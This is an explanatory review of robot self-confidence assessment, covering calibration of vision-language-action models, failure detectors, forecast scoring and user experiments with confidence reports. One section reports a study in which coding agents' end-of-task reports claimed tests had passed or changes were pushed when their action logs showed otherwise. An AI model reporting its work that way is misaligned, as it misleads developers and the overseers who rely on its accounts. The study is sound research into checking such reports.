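A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and produces commands for a robot's motors. Developers train it mostly on recordings of robots doing other tasks. These models have no list of states or transition probabilities, and most can't simulate what will happen after a movement, so they lack the information that outcome assessment needs.

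Some of these models choose each part of a movement from a fixed list of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether these probabilities could also measure the robot's confidence in the whole task. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen options just before the robot's first movement. A robot arm might have seven to average, six for how its hand moves and turns and one for opening or closing the gripper.

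They tested four models, OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, on a simulated set of household tasks called LIBERO. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and each model attempted every task from 50 starting positions, for 500 trials per suite. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the trials by confidence, divided them into 12 equal groups, and averaged the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the Brier score (lower is better) for a forecaster who always states the suite's success rate.

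| Model and suite | Success rate | Average gap | Brier score | Brier score for stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| NORA, Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| OpenVLA, 10 (long tasks) | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

Some of the gaps are small enough for the reports to be useful. But on the long tasks, OpenVLA's confidence was off by an average of 38 percentage points, and always reporting 50 percent would have been more accurate. UniVLA's confidence on the Spatial suite must have been mostly too low, since even reporting 100 percent every time would have overstated its success rate by less than 3 points. An operator who believed those reports would have kept the robot from doing tasks it almost always completes.

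The last column is more discouraging, because stating the success rate for every trial would have scored better than the robot's confidence in all 22 combinations of model and suite that Zollo and Zemel tested, including compressed versions of OpenVLA. This comparison favours the success rate, because nobody knows it before the trials. But the researchers also replaced each trial's confidence with the average confidence for its suite, and the Brier scores changed little. So the robot's confidence before it moves is of little use for predicting which attempts at familiar tasks will fail. A company with reliable records of how often those tasks succeed would do better to use them.

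In OpenVLA's trials, the robot's confidence became better calibrated until about halfway through the task, then calibration levelled off or got worse. The probabilities describe only the next movement, so confidence can stay high after the task has failed. For example, a robot that has knocked over the bottle may still have one obvious movement to make. An operator who relied on the reported confidence would leave the robot running needlessly.

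Zollo and Zemel used the wine bottle trials to illustrate a possible monitor that would stop the robot if it was touching an object, or about to touch one, and its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one trial, the monitor would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted a grasp that led to success.

They also tried two corrections that need few extra resources. One is to rephrase the instruction 20 times and report the average confidence across the versions. On the Spatial suite, this cut OpenVLA's average gap from 0.088 to 0.053 but made no real difference for MolmoAct. The rephrased instructions often led OpenVLA to choose a slightly different first movement, so the average partly reflects confidence in movements that the robot doesn't make.

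The other correction, Platt scaling, uses trials with known results to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each direction of movement, because the model's probabilities were much better calibrated for some directions than for others. This reduced the gap between confidence and success rate by up to about 20 percent compared with a single curve. It required about 100 trials with known results, which are easy to collect in a simulator but harder to collect on a real robot. The whole study was done in simulation, with models already adapted to these tasks.

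### Learning what failure looks like

Robots run by these models are supposed to handle new tasks, which is when an operator most needs a warning. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) note in *SAFE* that these models typically succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure would therefore give far too many false alarms.

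Gu and colleagues examined the values inside the robot's network just before it produces a movement. When they plotted these values for one model, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, so they trained a small network on successful and failed runs of several tasks to recognise that region. This small network produces a failure score during the run and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

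To test the method, they held some tasks back from training and measured how often a randomly chosen failed run got a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50 percent. Across four combinations of model and simulated tasks, the better of their two versions averaged 78 percent on unseen tasks, and the best competing method averaged 74 percent. On familiar tasks the difference was smaller, about 82 percent to 81. The competing method compared the same internal numbers directly with those from earlier runs, so most of the useful information seems to be in the numbers themselves.

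Measures based on the probabilities of OpenVLA's chosen movements scored between 50 and 54 percent on unseen tasks, hardly better than guessing. The tasks came from LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the one on which Zollo and Zemel found OpenVLA's confidence poorly calibrated. Measures based on the model's internal numbers did better, at 73 percent, but they still gave a failed run a lower failure score than a successful one about a quarter of the time.

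The researchers also tested a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and held back three tasks at a time. One version of their detector again did best, and the other did about as well as the strongest competitor. The detector raised alarms when the robot froze or an object slipped from its gripper. The experiment required 390 recorded failures, which a company might not want to collect with a heavy or dangerous robot.

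SAFE sets its alarm level by conformal prediction, using successful runs. If the user chooses 5 percent, no more than about 5 percent of successful runs should set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are wrong can be much higher. For example, if a robot fails on 100 of 1,000 runs, the detector might catch 60 of those failures and give 45 false alarms on the 900 successes, so only 57 percent of its alarms would be right. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the level. Gu and colleagues set the level on familiar tasks and applied it to unseen ones, where the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

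### Warnings without recorded failures

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) checks for two signs of trouble without needing examples of failure. One sign is an unfamiliar situation, which the software detects by comparing the network's internal numbers with those from its training data, allowing for how much the numbers normally vary.

The other sign is that the robot keeps changing its plan. Many of these models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. When a robot is doing well, the overlapping parts usually agree. Seligmann and colleagues measure the disagreement relative to the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre difference matters more in a slow, precise movement. They average it over recent steps, since a single change of plan is normal.

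They tested the method on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each model and task. The table gives results for the model π0.5. Each score is the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over every level of sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1. Random alarms would score the task's failure rate, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. The last column shows the best of three methods that need 32 samples at each step and are too slow to use while the robot works.

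| Task | Changing plans | Unfamiliar situation | Either sign | Best slow method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is dependable across tasks, but their figures for this model don't fully support that. Averaged over the six tasks, changing plans alone scores 0.83 and the combination scores 0.77. The sign of an unfamiliar situation did help with the drawer, and they found it often gives an earlier warning, which may be worth some false alarms if the robot is handling glass. The combination adds only one to three milliseconds to each step.

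Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its movements are consistent and the scene looks familiar.

### Which factors these methods cover

None of the methods for vision-language-action models scores the five factors separately. Zollo and Zemel's confidence estimate has the same aim as outcome assessment, but only for a yes-or-no standard, so it can't show whether the robot will put the bottle down safely or leave it on the edge of the rack. VLA-FAIL's check for unfamiliar situations is closest to model validity. SAFE implements past experience by using failures on some tasks to warn of failures on others. A robot that keeps changing its plan is probably planning badly, but this is a much weaker test of solver quality than a comparison with a trusted planner.

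Intent alignment gets the least attention, and some researchers are using a second model to cover part of it. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines a check on changing plans with a vision-language model that analyzes video of the robot and answers questions about its progress. *Guardian* (2025) describes a model that was trained on examples of failure and detects errors in both planning and execution. Adding this model to an existing robot system improved the system's success rate in simulation and on real robots. Such a monitor could detect that a robot has put the wrong bowl in the microwave, though running a large model takes time. It can compare the robot's work only with the instruction it receives, so it would miss anything the user forgot to mention.

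## How can anyone check that a robot's self-confidence is justified?

A robot's report of its own competence usually comes from the same software that plans and carries out the task, so one mistake can spoil both. Suppose a doughnut truck has to pass five junctions where a gang might catch it. If its model puts the chance of being caught at 10 percent per junction, the truck will report a 59 percent chance of getting through (0.9⁵). If the real chance of being caught is 30 percent per junction, it will get through only 17 percent of the time. Simulating more journeys with the same model would narrow the margin of error around 59 percent without correcting the estimate.

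A solver quality score wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the trusted planner uses the same model and underestimates the gang just as badly. The person who reads the report may not spot the problem. According to *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, soldiers need only ten days of training to operate the Raven, a small surveillance drone.

### A machine version of the Dunning-Kruger effect

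Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little competence in an area to overestimate their ability. One explanation is that people need much the same knowledge to evaluate work as to do it well. Similarly, the truck evaluates its plan with the same model that produced it. But robots can also be underconfident. UniVLA reported low confidence on household tasks that it almost always completed.

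Two features of the self-confidence framework help people check a robot's reports. The factors form a hierarchy, so a low solver score is a reason to doubt a high outcome score, and a low model score is a reason to doubt both. People set the competency standards, so the robot can't lower them to improve its scores.

Israelsen and colleagues say that these features give only "limited protection", because most of the data behind the scores still comes from the robot's own version of the task. The truck can't change the requirement to arrive within ten steps, but its model still forecasts how many steps it will take. The hierarchy also depends heavily on the score for model validity, which has no agreed formula and normally requires records of real runs.

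Israelsen and colleagues argue against trying to check every assumption in a robot's software, because a sophisticated robot may rely on a huge number of them, and checking them all could take more computing than making the robot's decisions. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter, so an agent can at best detect what they built it to look for.

Suppose the roadside sensors recognise motorcycles by their sound, and the gang switches to cars. The sensors detect nothing, so the truck's software treats the roads as clear and reports high self-confidence. A program that checks for broken sensors would find nothing wrong, because the sensors are working as designed.

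### Scoring forecasts against results

To find such errors, engineers need to compare the robot's forecasts with what happens. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and result. Acharya and colleagues used it to test their learned models.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 6 of 10 tasks and reports a 90 percent chance of success before each one. Its Brier score is

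(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33.

If it reports 60 percent each time, the score is

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.

The more accurate report gets a lower score, which is better. If the true chance of success is 60 percent, reporting 60 percent gives the best expected score, so designers gain nothing by making the robot exaggerate or hedge.

A robot that always reports 60 percent confidence and succeeds 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its reports are useless for choosing between tasks, because they are the same for an easy task as for a hopeless one. Detecting this requires measuring discrimination, which is how well the reports separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. The usual measure is the one Gu and colleagues used for SAFE. Applied to confidence reports, it is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher report than a randomly chosen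 failure, with ties counting as half.

The table compares five imaginary robots, each with 100 tasks. The first four succeed in 60 of them.

| Reports | Average gap between report and success rate | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 60 tasks (54 succeed), 15% for 40 tasks (6 succeed) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
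| 90% before every success, 80% before every failure | 38 points | 1 | 0.26 |
| Always 0%, and always fails | 0 | Not defined | 0 |

The robot that reports 90 or 80 percent separates successes from failures perfectly, but its Brier score is worse than that of the robot that always reports 60 percent. An engineer who noticed the pattern could fix the first robot's reports by relabelling them. Relabelling couldn't make the second robot's reports informative, because they are all the same.

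The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination as follows:

Brier score = calibration penalty − discrimination credit + s(1 − s)

Here s is the overall success rate. Engineers group tasks by the robot's report. The penalty is the average squared gap between each group's report and its success rate, and the credit is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and s. For the robot that reports 90 or 15 percent, the penalty is 0, the credit is 0.135 and s(1 − s) is 0.24, so the result is 0 − 0.135 + 0.24 = 0.105.

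The last term depends only on how often the robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time and always reports 99 percent scores about 0.01, even though its reports do not distinguish its successes from its failures. Comparing two robots' Brier scores is therefore fair only if they attempted the same tasks and succeeded about equally often. A robot that always fails and always reports a 0 percent chance of success gets a perfect score. As Israelsen and colleagues note, the Brier score measures how good the forecasts are, not how well the robot does its job.

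The Brier score works only with probabilities, and an outcome score from −1 to 1 generally isn't a probability. So engineers have to test the forecast used to calculate the outcome score, such as the share of simulated journeys that meet the standard.

Israelsen and colleagues mention testing forecasts against real or simulated results. Simulated results are much easier to get, but they test a forecast fairly only if they come from a different and better model than the one that produced it. If the truck at the five junctions compares its 59 percent forecast with journeys from its own simulator, it will look perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. On the real roads, the same forecast would score 0.32, which is worse than always answering 50 percent.

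### Accuracy is only one of four criteria

DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced a programme to develop machine learning systems that continuously assess their own performance. Its officials were concerned that autonomous systems couldn't tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting affected their competence. The call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, added that learning systems had become so complex that traditional verification and validation was increasingly unrealistic for end users. Four companies won contracts worth $20.9 million in total.

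According to Israelsen and colleagues, the programme asked its research teams to specify metrics for four aspects of self-assessment. The last column gives examples for the truck.

| Criterion | Question | How the truck could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects competence? | It ignores fog |
| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each influence right? | It includes fog but underestimates how badly fog affects the sensors |
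| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | It reports 90% and succeeds 60% of the time |
| Reliability | Does the robot keep to the level it stated? | It starts at 90% but falls to 60% as its sensors wear out |

(These meanings of coverage and reliability differ from those in intent alignment and in reliability measures.)

The Brier score tests fidelity, and good fidelity can hide poor coverage. If engineers test the truck only on clear nights, it may report 90 percent confidence and succeed 90 percent of the time, even if its confidence estimate ignores fog. Its reports will become wrong in the first foggy week, although nothing about the truck has changed.

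Coverage is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong. A company could estimate it roughly by investigating real failures. If the truck's assessment includes the causes of 15 out of 20 failures, it covers about three quarters of the causes that have mattered so far. The estimate would still miss causes that haven't led to a failure yet.

### Measuring whether reports help the robot choose

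*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) collects metrics for the robot's assessment of itself, how it communicates the result, how well the person understands that result, and how well the robot interprets the person's response. It lists 13 metrics for the self-assessment alone.

The accuracy versus rejection curve shows how a robot's success rate changes as it refuses more of the tasks it is least confident about. Of the two robots that succeed in 60 of 100 tasks, one reports 90 percent confidence on 60 tasks and 15 percent on the other 40. If it refuses those 40, its success rate on the rest rises to 90 percent. The robot that always reports 60 percent has no basis for choosing which tasks to refuse, so its success rate stays at about 60 percent.

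Another metric, risk-averse reward, puts a value on each success, failure and refusal. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs 2 and a refusal earns nothing. Attempting a task is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above two thirds. If each robot follows its own reports, the results over 100 tasks are:

- The robot that always reports 90 percent attempts everything and loses 20.
- The robot that always reports 60 percent refuses everything and earns 0.
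- The robot that reports 90 or 15 percent attempts 60 tasks and earns 42.
- The robot that reports 90 or 80 percent attempts everything and loses 20, despite its perfect discrimination.
- The robot that always fails refuses everything and earns 0, despite its perfect Brier score.

This metric comes closer to what a company wants to know, but the result depends on the values the company chooses. If a failure subtracted only 1, attempting all 100 tasks would give a total of 20.

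Forecasting time is how long before a failure the robot predicts it. A truck that predicts every robbery two seconds in advance could be excellent at telling failures from successes and still give the dispatcher no time to act. Another metric compares predicted and actual completion times, which is useful when success means meeting a deadline.

Norton and colleagues describe the list of metrics as a starting point and warn that some have not yet been thoroughly tested in experiments. They also suggest that when a robot fails at a task it expected to do well, it should consider whether the cause was its own lack of ability or circumstances beyond its control. This check has the same circularity, because a truck that underestimates the gang might classify every robbery as bad luck and leave its self-confidence unchanged. Someone else should therefore review the robot's explanations.

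### A second model that checks the first

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to judge when a robot's forecast is likely to be right. Their first-level assessor was assumption-alignment tracking, which compares the present readings of its checkers with readings from earlier runs. It predicts success if it puts the chance of success above 50 percent, and failure otherwise. The second-level model then estimates the probability that this prediction is correct, using four pieces of information:

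- how closely the present readings match the nearest earlier ones;
- how sure the first-level assessor is of its prediction;
- how much of the forecast total cost, such as time, the robot has already used;
- how much of the task it has completed.

The researchers trained the second model, a random forest, on data the first had not learned from, together with the real outcomes. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees. They tested the second model on a simulated robot navigating to its charger and on the real arm that arranges nine blocks on a tabletop. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the predictions were right.

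| Method | Navigation: discrimination | Navigation: calibration error | Arm: discrimination | Arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First level with the extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Platt scaling also reduced the calibration error on the navigation task to 0.7 percent. It hardly changed discrimination, because its curve keeps the forecasts in the same order.

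The improvement in calibration is convincing, but the discrimination figures for the two levels are not directly comparable. The first-level figures measure how well the assessor separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second-level figures measure how well the new model separates the assessor's correct predictions from its incorrect ones. An operator could combine the two outputs. For example, if the first level predicts success but the second gives that prediction a 30 percent chance of being correct, the operator should expect failure. Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the outputs to future work, so their results don't show how much better the final forecasts would be.

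The data from the arm consists of nearly 14,000 moments, many from the same runs. Neighbouring moments in a run resemble each other, so the test is strict only if each run was kept entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The paper doesn't specify whether the data was split this way.

The second model can correct the first because it was trained on real outcomes. But those outcomes came mostly from problems the researchers created, such as camera faults and errors in the robot's speed or movement. A new kind of fault may produce readings unlike any earlier ones, which could lead the model to report lower confidence. If no checker responds to the fault, the readings will look familiar, and both models may be wrong while reporting high confidence. A third model trained on the same readings would have the same problem.

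### When agents describe their work in words

Robots controlled by language models can report in sentences, which are harder to score than probabilities. The best evidence about such reports comes from software. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands for a developer. At the end of a job, the agent writes a message describing what it did.

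The researchers used a public collection of 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 actions, in which developers worked with an agent on their own projects. They compared the agent's plan and final report with a log of its actions. The surrounding software records the log automatically, so the agent can't leave anything out. A language model divided each report into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action, using fixed rules where possible and the language model otherwise.

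On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in its session. Much of the omission is due to the reports' length. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even an accurate report could match only about 7 percent of the actions. Many omitted actions, such as opening a file to read it, may not matter to the developer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports have to be shorter than logs. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher, so omissions were a poor predictor of those changes.

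Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. The study doesn't establish how common such claims are. The language model classified 35 percent of claims as unsupported, but when the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they agreed with it only 56 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the model had usually rated the claim as better supported than they did, so they treat 35 percent as a lower bound.

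They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured it. When every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and larger departures leave more room for a closer match to the plan. The trend is therefore weaker evidence of misleading reports than it first appears.

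The percentages don't apply to robots. The sessions all involved coding, and 83 percent used the same agent, Claude Code. The reports also describe finished work, while a self-confidence report usually forecasts how a task will go before it begins. A score from outcome assessment comes from a formula, so engineers can repeat the calculation and see which simulated journeys produced it, which they can't do with a sentence that a language model wrote.

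A robot's reports, like any other agent's, need to be checked against a record that the agent doesn't write, but a log of commands is weaker evidence for a robot. The log may show that the robot closed its gripper and moved its arm to the rack even though the bottle is still on the table. To check a report that the truck has delivered the doughnuts, the company needs a signature from the customer.

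### Why the tests have to come from outside

A test on real roads, like a reliability measure, can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. A company that also records the truck's forecast before each run can find out whether the forecasts can be trusted.

A small number of trials can reveal large errors in a robot's reported confidence. Suppose a truck reports a 90 percent chance of success before each of 20 deliveries. If the reports are right, there is about a 1 percent chance that it will complete 14 or fewer. If its real success rate is 60 percent, that chance is about 87 percent. Twenty deliveries would usually be enough to expose that much overconfidence, though not a fault that appears only in rare conditions. People who did not build the truck's model should choose some of the test conditions, because the people who built it will tend to choose conditions they have already thought about.

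The company also has to test the truck when it reports low self-confidence. If the dispatcher cancels every delivery with a low report, nobody will find out whether the truck would have got through on those nights. The company could send a few trucks out empty on such nights, though it might lose some of them.

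## Do reports given before a task lead people to use robots better?

A well-tested forecast is useless to the doughnut company if its dispatcher ignores it. The main evidence on how people respond to self-confidence reports given before a task comes from two online experiments. They had 410 participants in total, who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. In both experiments, tasks went better with reports than without them, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the information in the reports.

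### Forty deliveries to send or cancel

Brett Israelsen ran the larger experiment for his 2019 doctoral thesis, using a simulated version of the doughnut delivery. Each of 255 people decided 40 times whether to send the truck or cancel. Everyone saw a map of each delivery problem, so even people without a report had some information to base their decisions on. The destination and the starting points of the truck and the gang varied between problems. Each person stayed in one of four groups, which had about 64 members each if Israelsen divided people evenly. One group got a report of the truck's outcome score, another its solver quality, another both, and a control group neither. The software converted each score into a rating on a short scale.

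According to Israelsen and colleagues, people earned money when a truck got through, and received a heavy penalty if the gang caught it and a light one if they cancelled the delivery. Suppose they gained 1 point for a successful delivery, lost 0.25 for a cancellation and lost 3 for a capture, and half of the 40 trucks would get through if sent. Someone who sent every truck would finish with −40 points, and someone who cancelled every delivery would finish with −10. Someone who could tell in advance which trucks would get through, and sent only those, would finish with 15.

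Under rules like these, a report that only made people bolder would lower their scores, while one that only made them more cautious could raise their scores but would lead them to complete fewer deliveries. Israelsen and Ahmed wrote in 2022 that reports had a strong positive effect on the total score, and the 2024 paper adds that people with both reports completed more deliveries on average. Together, these results suggest that people became better at choosing which trucks to send. The reports had a weaker positive effect on trust, which Israelsen measured with a questionnaire afterwards, and hardly any effect on how long people took to decide.

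### Did people need both reports?

The two summaries differ on which reports helped. Israelsen and Ahmed say that having "either/both" reports helped. Israelsen and colleagues write that the group with both reports did significantly better than the other groups, and don't mention a benefit from either report alone. Neither summary gives each group's average score, which would show whether either report helped on its own.

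They could both be right. The table shows two sets of imaginary average scores that would fit both descriptions.

| Reports shown | One report alone doesn't help | One report alone helps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Outcome only | 100 | 115 |
| Solver quality only | 100 | 115 |
| Both | 130 | 130 |

A common analysis of such an experiment compares everyone who got a certain report with everyone who didn't. In both columns, people who got the outcome report average 15 points more than people who didn't, and the difference is the same for the solver quality report. The group with both reports also comes first in both columns. The safest reading is that getting both reports helped and the benefit of getting only one is uncertain.

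Whether people need both reports matters to a company that wants a simple display. In theory, the outcome report should have provided most of the benefit, because a poor plan already lowers the outcome score. Solver quality helps to explain a low score, but people who could only send or cancel a delivery had little use for an explanation. If people did need both reports, designers would have to find out why. People may have found two ratings more convincing than one, or the outcome rating may have been too coarse to separate similar deliveries.

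### Crossing a map that people couldn't see

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. Their 155 participants supervised a simulated robot that had to cross a grid of about 30 by 8 squares. They could switch between automatic and manual driving at any time, or abort the task. Entering a crater ended the task in failure. Debris knocked the robot onto a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself. The map showed only the area around the robot and the places it had already been.

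People began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each move by hand. Someone who drove 30 squares by hand would keep 2 points, the same as someone who aborted immediately. If the robot had more than a 40 percent chance of success, relying entirely on automatic driving would earn more on average than aborting, since 0.4 × 5 = 2.

Before some tasks, the robot displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The rating could be "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". For one group, the rating came from an outcome score based on 100 simulated journeys. For another group, the software picked the rating at random. Everyone also did tasks with no report. The researchers explained the ratings beforehand and gave people a short quiz.

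They also varied how well the robot drove. In half of the design, the robot followed its best policy, and in the other half it followed this policy only half the time and otherwise moved at random. The paper describes simulating journeys with the full policy, apparently for both kinds of robot. If so, even the calculated reports were too confident for the robots that drove badly. The paper doesn't show whether people gave those reports less weight.

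The simulations used the real positions of the craters and debris, but people couldn't see most of these when they started. So a report of "bad" warned them about hidden obstacles as well as the robot's ability to get past them. A better map might have provided some of the same benefit.

### Fewer failures and more aborted tasks

Conlon and colleagues found that teams failed less often with calculated reports than with no reports. They describe the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22. Cramér's V measures how strongly two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. But the test result in the paper, a chi-squared value of 19.8 from 904 tasks, implies a smaller effect:

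V = √(19.8 / 904) ≈ 0.15.

The test compares the whole mix of successes, failures and aborts, and people aborted more tasks when they had a report. Some of the drop in failures could come from people aborting tasks that would have failed. Under the bonus rules, aborting a task that would have failed saves 2 points, but aborting one that would have succeeded loses 3, so extra aborts raise the total score only if more than 60 percent of those tasks would have failed. The paper doesn't report how many points people earned, so it gives weaker evidence than Israelsen's experiment about whether they made better decisions overall.

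The test also treats every task as independent, although most people seem to have done eight each. One very careful or careless person could therefore influence several results, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the paper's very small p-value suggests.

The effect on who drove was clearer. Conlon and colleagues calculated a "control proportion" for each task:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves)

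This measure runs from −1, when the person makes every move, to 1, when the robot makes every move. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, it is 0.6. People left much more of the driving to the robot when the report was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". The paper reports no significant difference between "bad" and "very bad", or between "good" and "very good". People may have treated the five-point scale mostly as a yes-or-no answer.

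People still used automatic driving for part of the journey after a poor report. Conlon and colleagues suggest this could be a bias towards automation. It could also be good judgement, because every move by hand cost money and the robot might have been safe on the first ten squares even if there were craters further on. A single rating for the whole journey did not help people decide where to take over.

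### Why random reports make a useful control

Reports might improve results even if they contain no information about the task. A report could remind people that the robot can fail, so they watch it more closely. Comparing people who get calculated reports with people who get none can't separate this effect from the value of the information, but adding a group that gets random reports can.

Suppose teams fail on 30 percent of tasks without reports and on 20 percent with calculated reports. If they also fail on 20 percent with random reports, the calculation has added nothing, and a simple reminder to watch the robot might work as well. If they fail on 30 percent with random reports, the information in the calculated reports probably explains the improvement. If they fail on 35 percent with random reports, bad information does harm, and a company should be reluctant to display scores it hasn't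 tested.

Conlon and colleagues collected the data for this comparison and charted the results for random reports, but left them out of their statistical tests of outcomes and trust. Their finding of fewer failures therefore comes only from comparing calculated reports with no reports. According to the two summaries, Israelsen's experiment had no random reports. The group that received both reports may have paid more attention simply because it had more to read.

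When Conlon and colleagues analysed all the reports together, including the random ones, they saw that people tended to follow them whether or not they were accurate. A random "very bad" could lead someone to take over from a robot that would have managed well (disuse), and a random "very good" could lead to misuse. Since the reports affected what people did, their accuracy should matter too, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

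Random reports are also an imperfect control because they change the mix of ratings. Each of the five ratings should appear about a fifth of the time, while the calculated reports seem never to have included "fair". If most calculated reports were favourable, the random group would get more warnings and would probably take over more often for that reason alone. The researchers could have avoided this by shuffling the calculated reports among the tasks, so that both groups saw each rating equally often and only the match between report and task differed.

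The absence of "fair" also suggests that most of the tasks were clearly easy or clearly hard for the robot. Reports are most likely to look useful for tasks like these. They would help a dispatcher less if nearly all the deliveries had a 50 to 70 percent chance of success.

### One experiment, two papers

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed also published *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* in the same year. A report like the one in the title could be useful because it discourages people from relying on the robot. According to the abstract, reports helped people understand when reliance was appropriate, which led to better performance, informed choices of autonomy level and increased trust.

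The two papers probably report the same experiment. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both under a single study of 155 people, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

The papers also leave different impressions about trust. The abstract of *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* lists increased trust among the results. In the other paper, people who received calculated reports rated the robot slightly more capable and reliable than people without reports did, but neither difference was statistically significant. If reports had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 6 percent of the time for capability and 25 percent for reliability.

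Even those figures probably overstate the evidence that reports raised trust. People rated their trust after each set of four tasks, so 155 people with two sets each would give 310 ratings. The paper's trust tests imply far more data points, so the analysis seems to have counted each rating several times.

### When a small rise in trust is good news

Israelsen and colleagues think the small rise in trust in the truck experiment shows that people's expectations roughly matched the truck's real ability. The deliveries were difficult, and people could see how often the truck failed. A large rise would have suggested that people were impressed by the mere presence of a report.

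Decisions can improve a lot while average trust stays the same. For example, the truck completes 95 percent of its runs on clear nights, 35 percent on stormy ones and 80 percent overall. Accurate reports would leave the dispatcher's average expectation at 80 percent, but the dispatcher would stop sending the truck into storms. The reports would improve what Lee and See call the resolution of trust.

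But a small change in average trust doesn't prove that this happened. The same result could occur if people ignored the reports when they filled in the questionnaire, or if the questions measured the wrong thing. Conlon and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire led people to rate the robot's driving rather than its ability to assess itself. People did rate the robot that drove well more than a standard deviation higher for capability than the one that often moved at random. Calculated reports had an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures.

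To find out whether trust follows competence, researchers would have to measure trust for each task and compare it with the robot's chance of success. A single questionnaire at the end can't measure trust task by task. The control proportion comes closer, because it shows that people rely on the robot more after good reports and less after bad ones. But it measures reliance, which also depends on the drawbacks of driving by hand.

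### Would the benefit carry over to real robots?

Both experiments used simulations that suited the reports. The truck reports relied on the assumption that the truck's model and its understanding of the user's wishes were ideal, which wouldn't always be true on real roads. So the truck experiment is best read as a test of how much people gain from reports that are mostly right.

Taking over was also unusually easy in the grid experiment. Debris didn't affect a robot under manual control, and people could see nearby craters, so a careful person could usually drive safely by hand. That made taking over a sensible response to a report of low confidence. Someone driving a real robot over a slow video link may do worse than the robot would, even when it reports low confidence, so a report that leads them to take over could make the outcome worse.

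The participants had little else to do and little to lose except a small bonus. A supervisor with several robots and a busy radio might not read every report, or might follow reports without thinking because there is no time to check them. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' workload affected their use of automation more than their stated trust did, so results from people with a single task may not apply to a control room.

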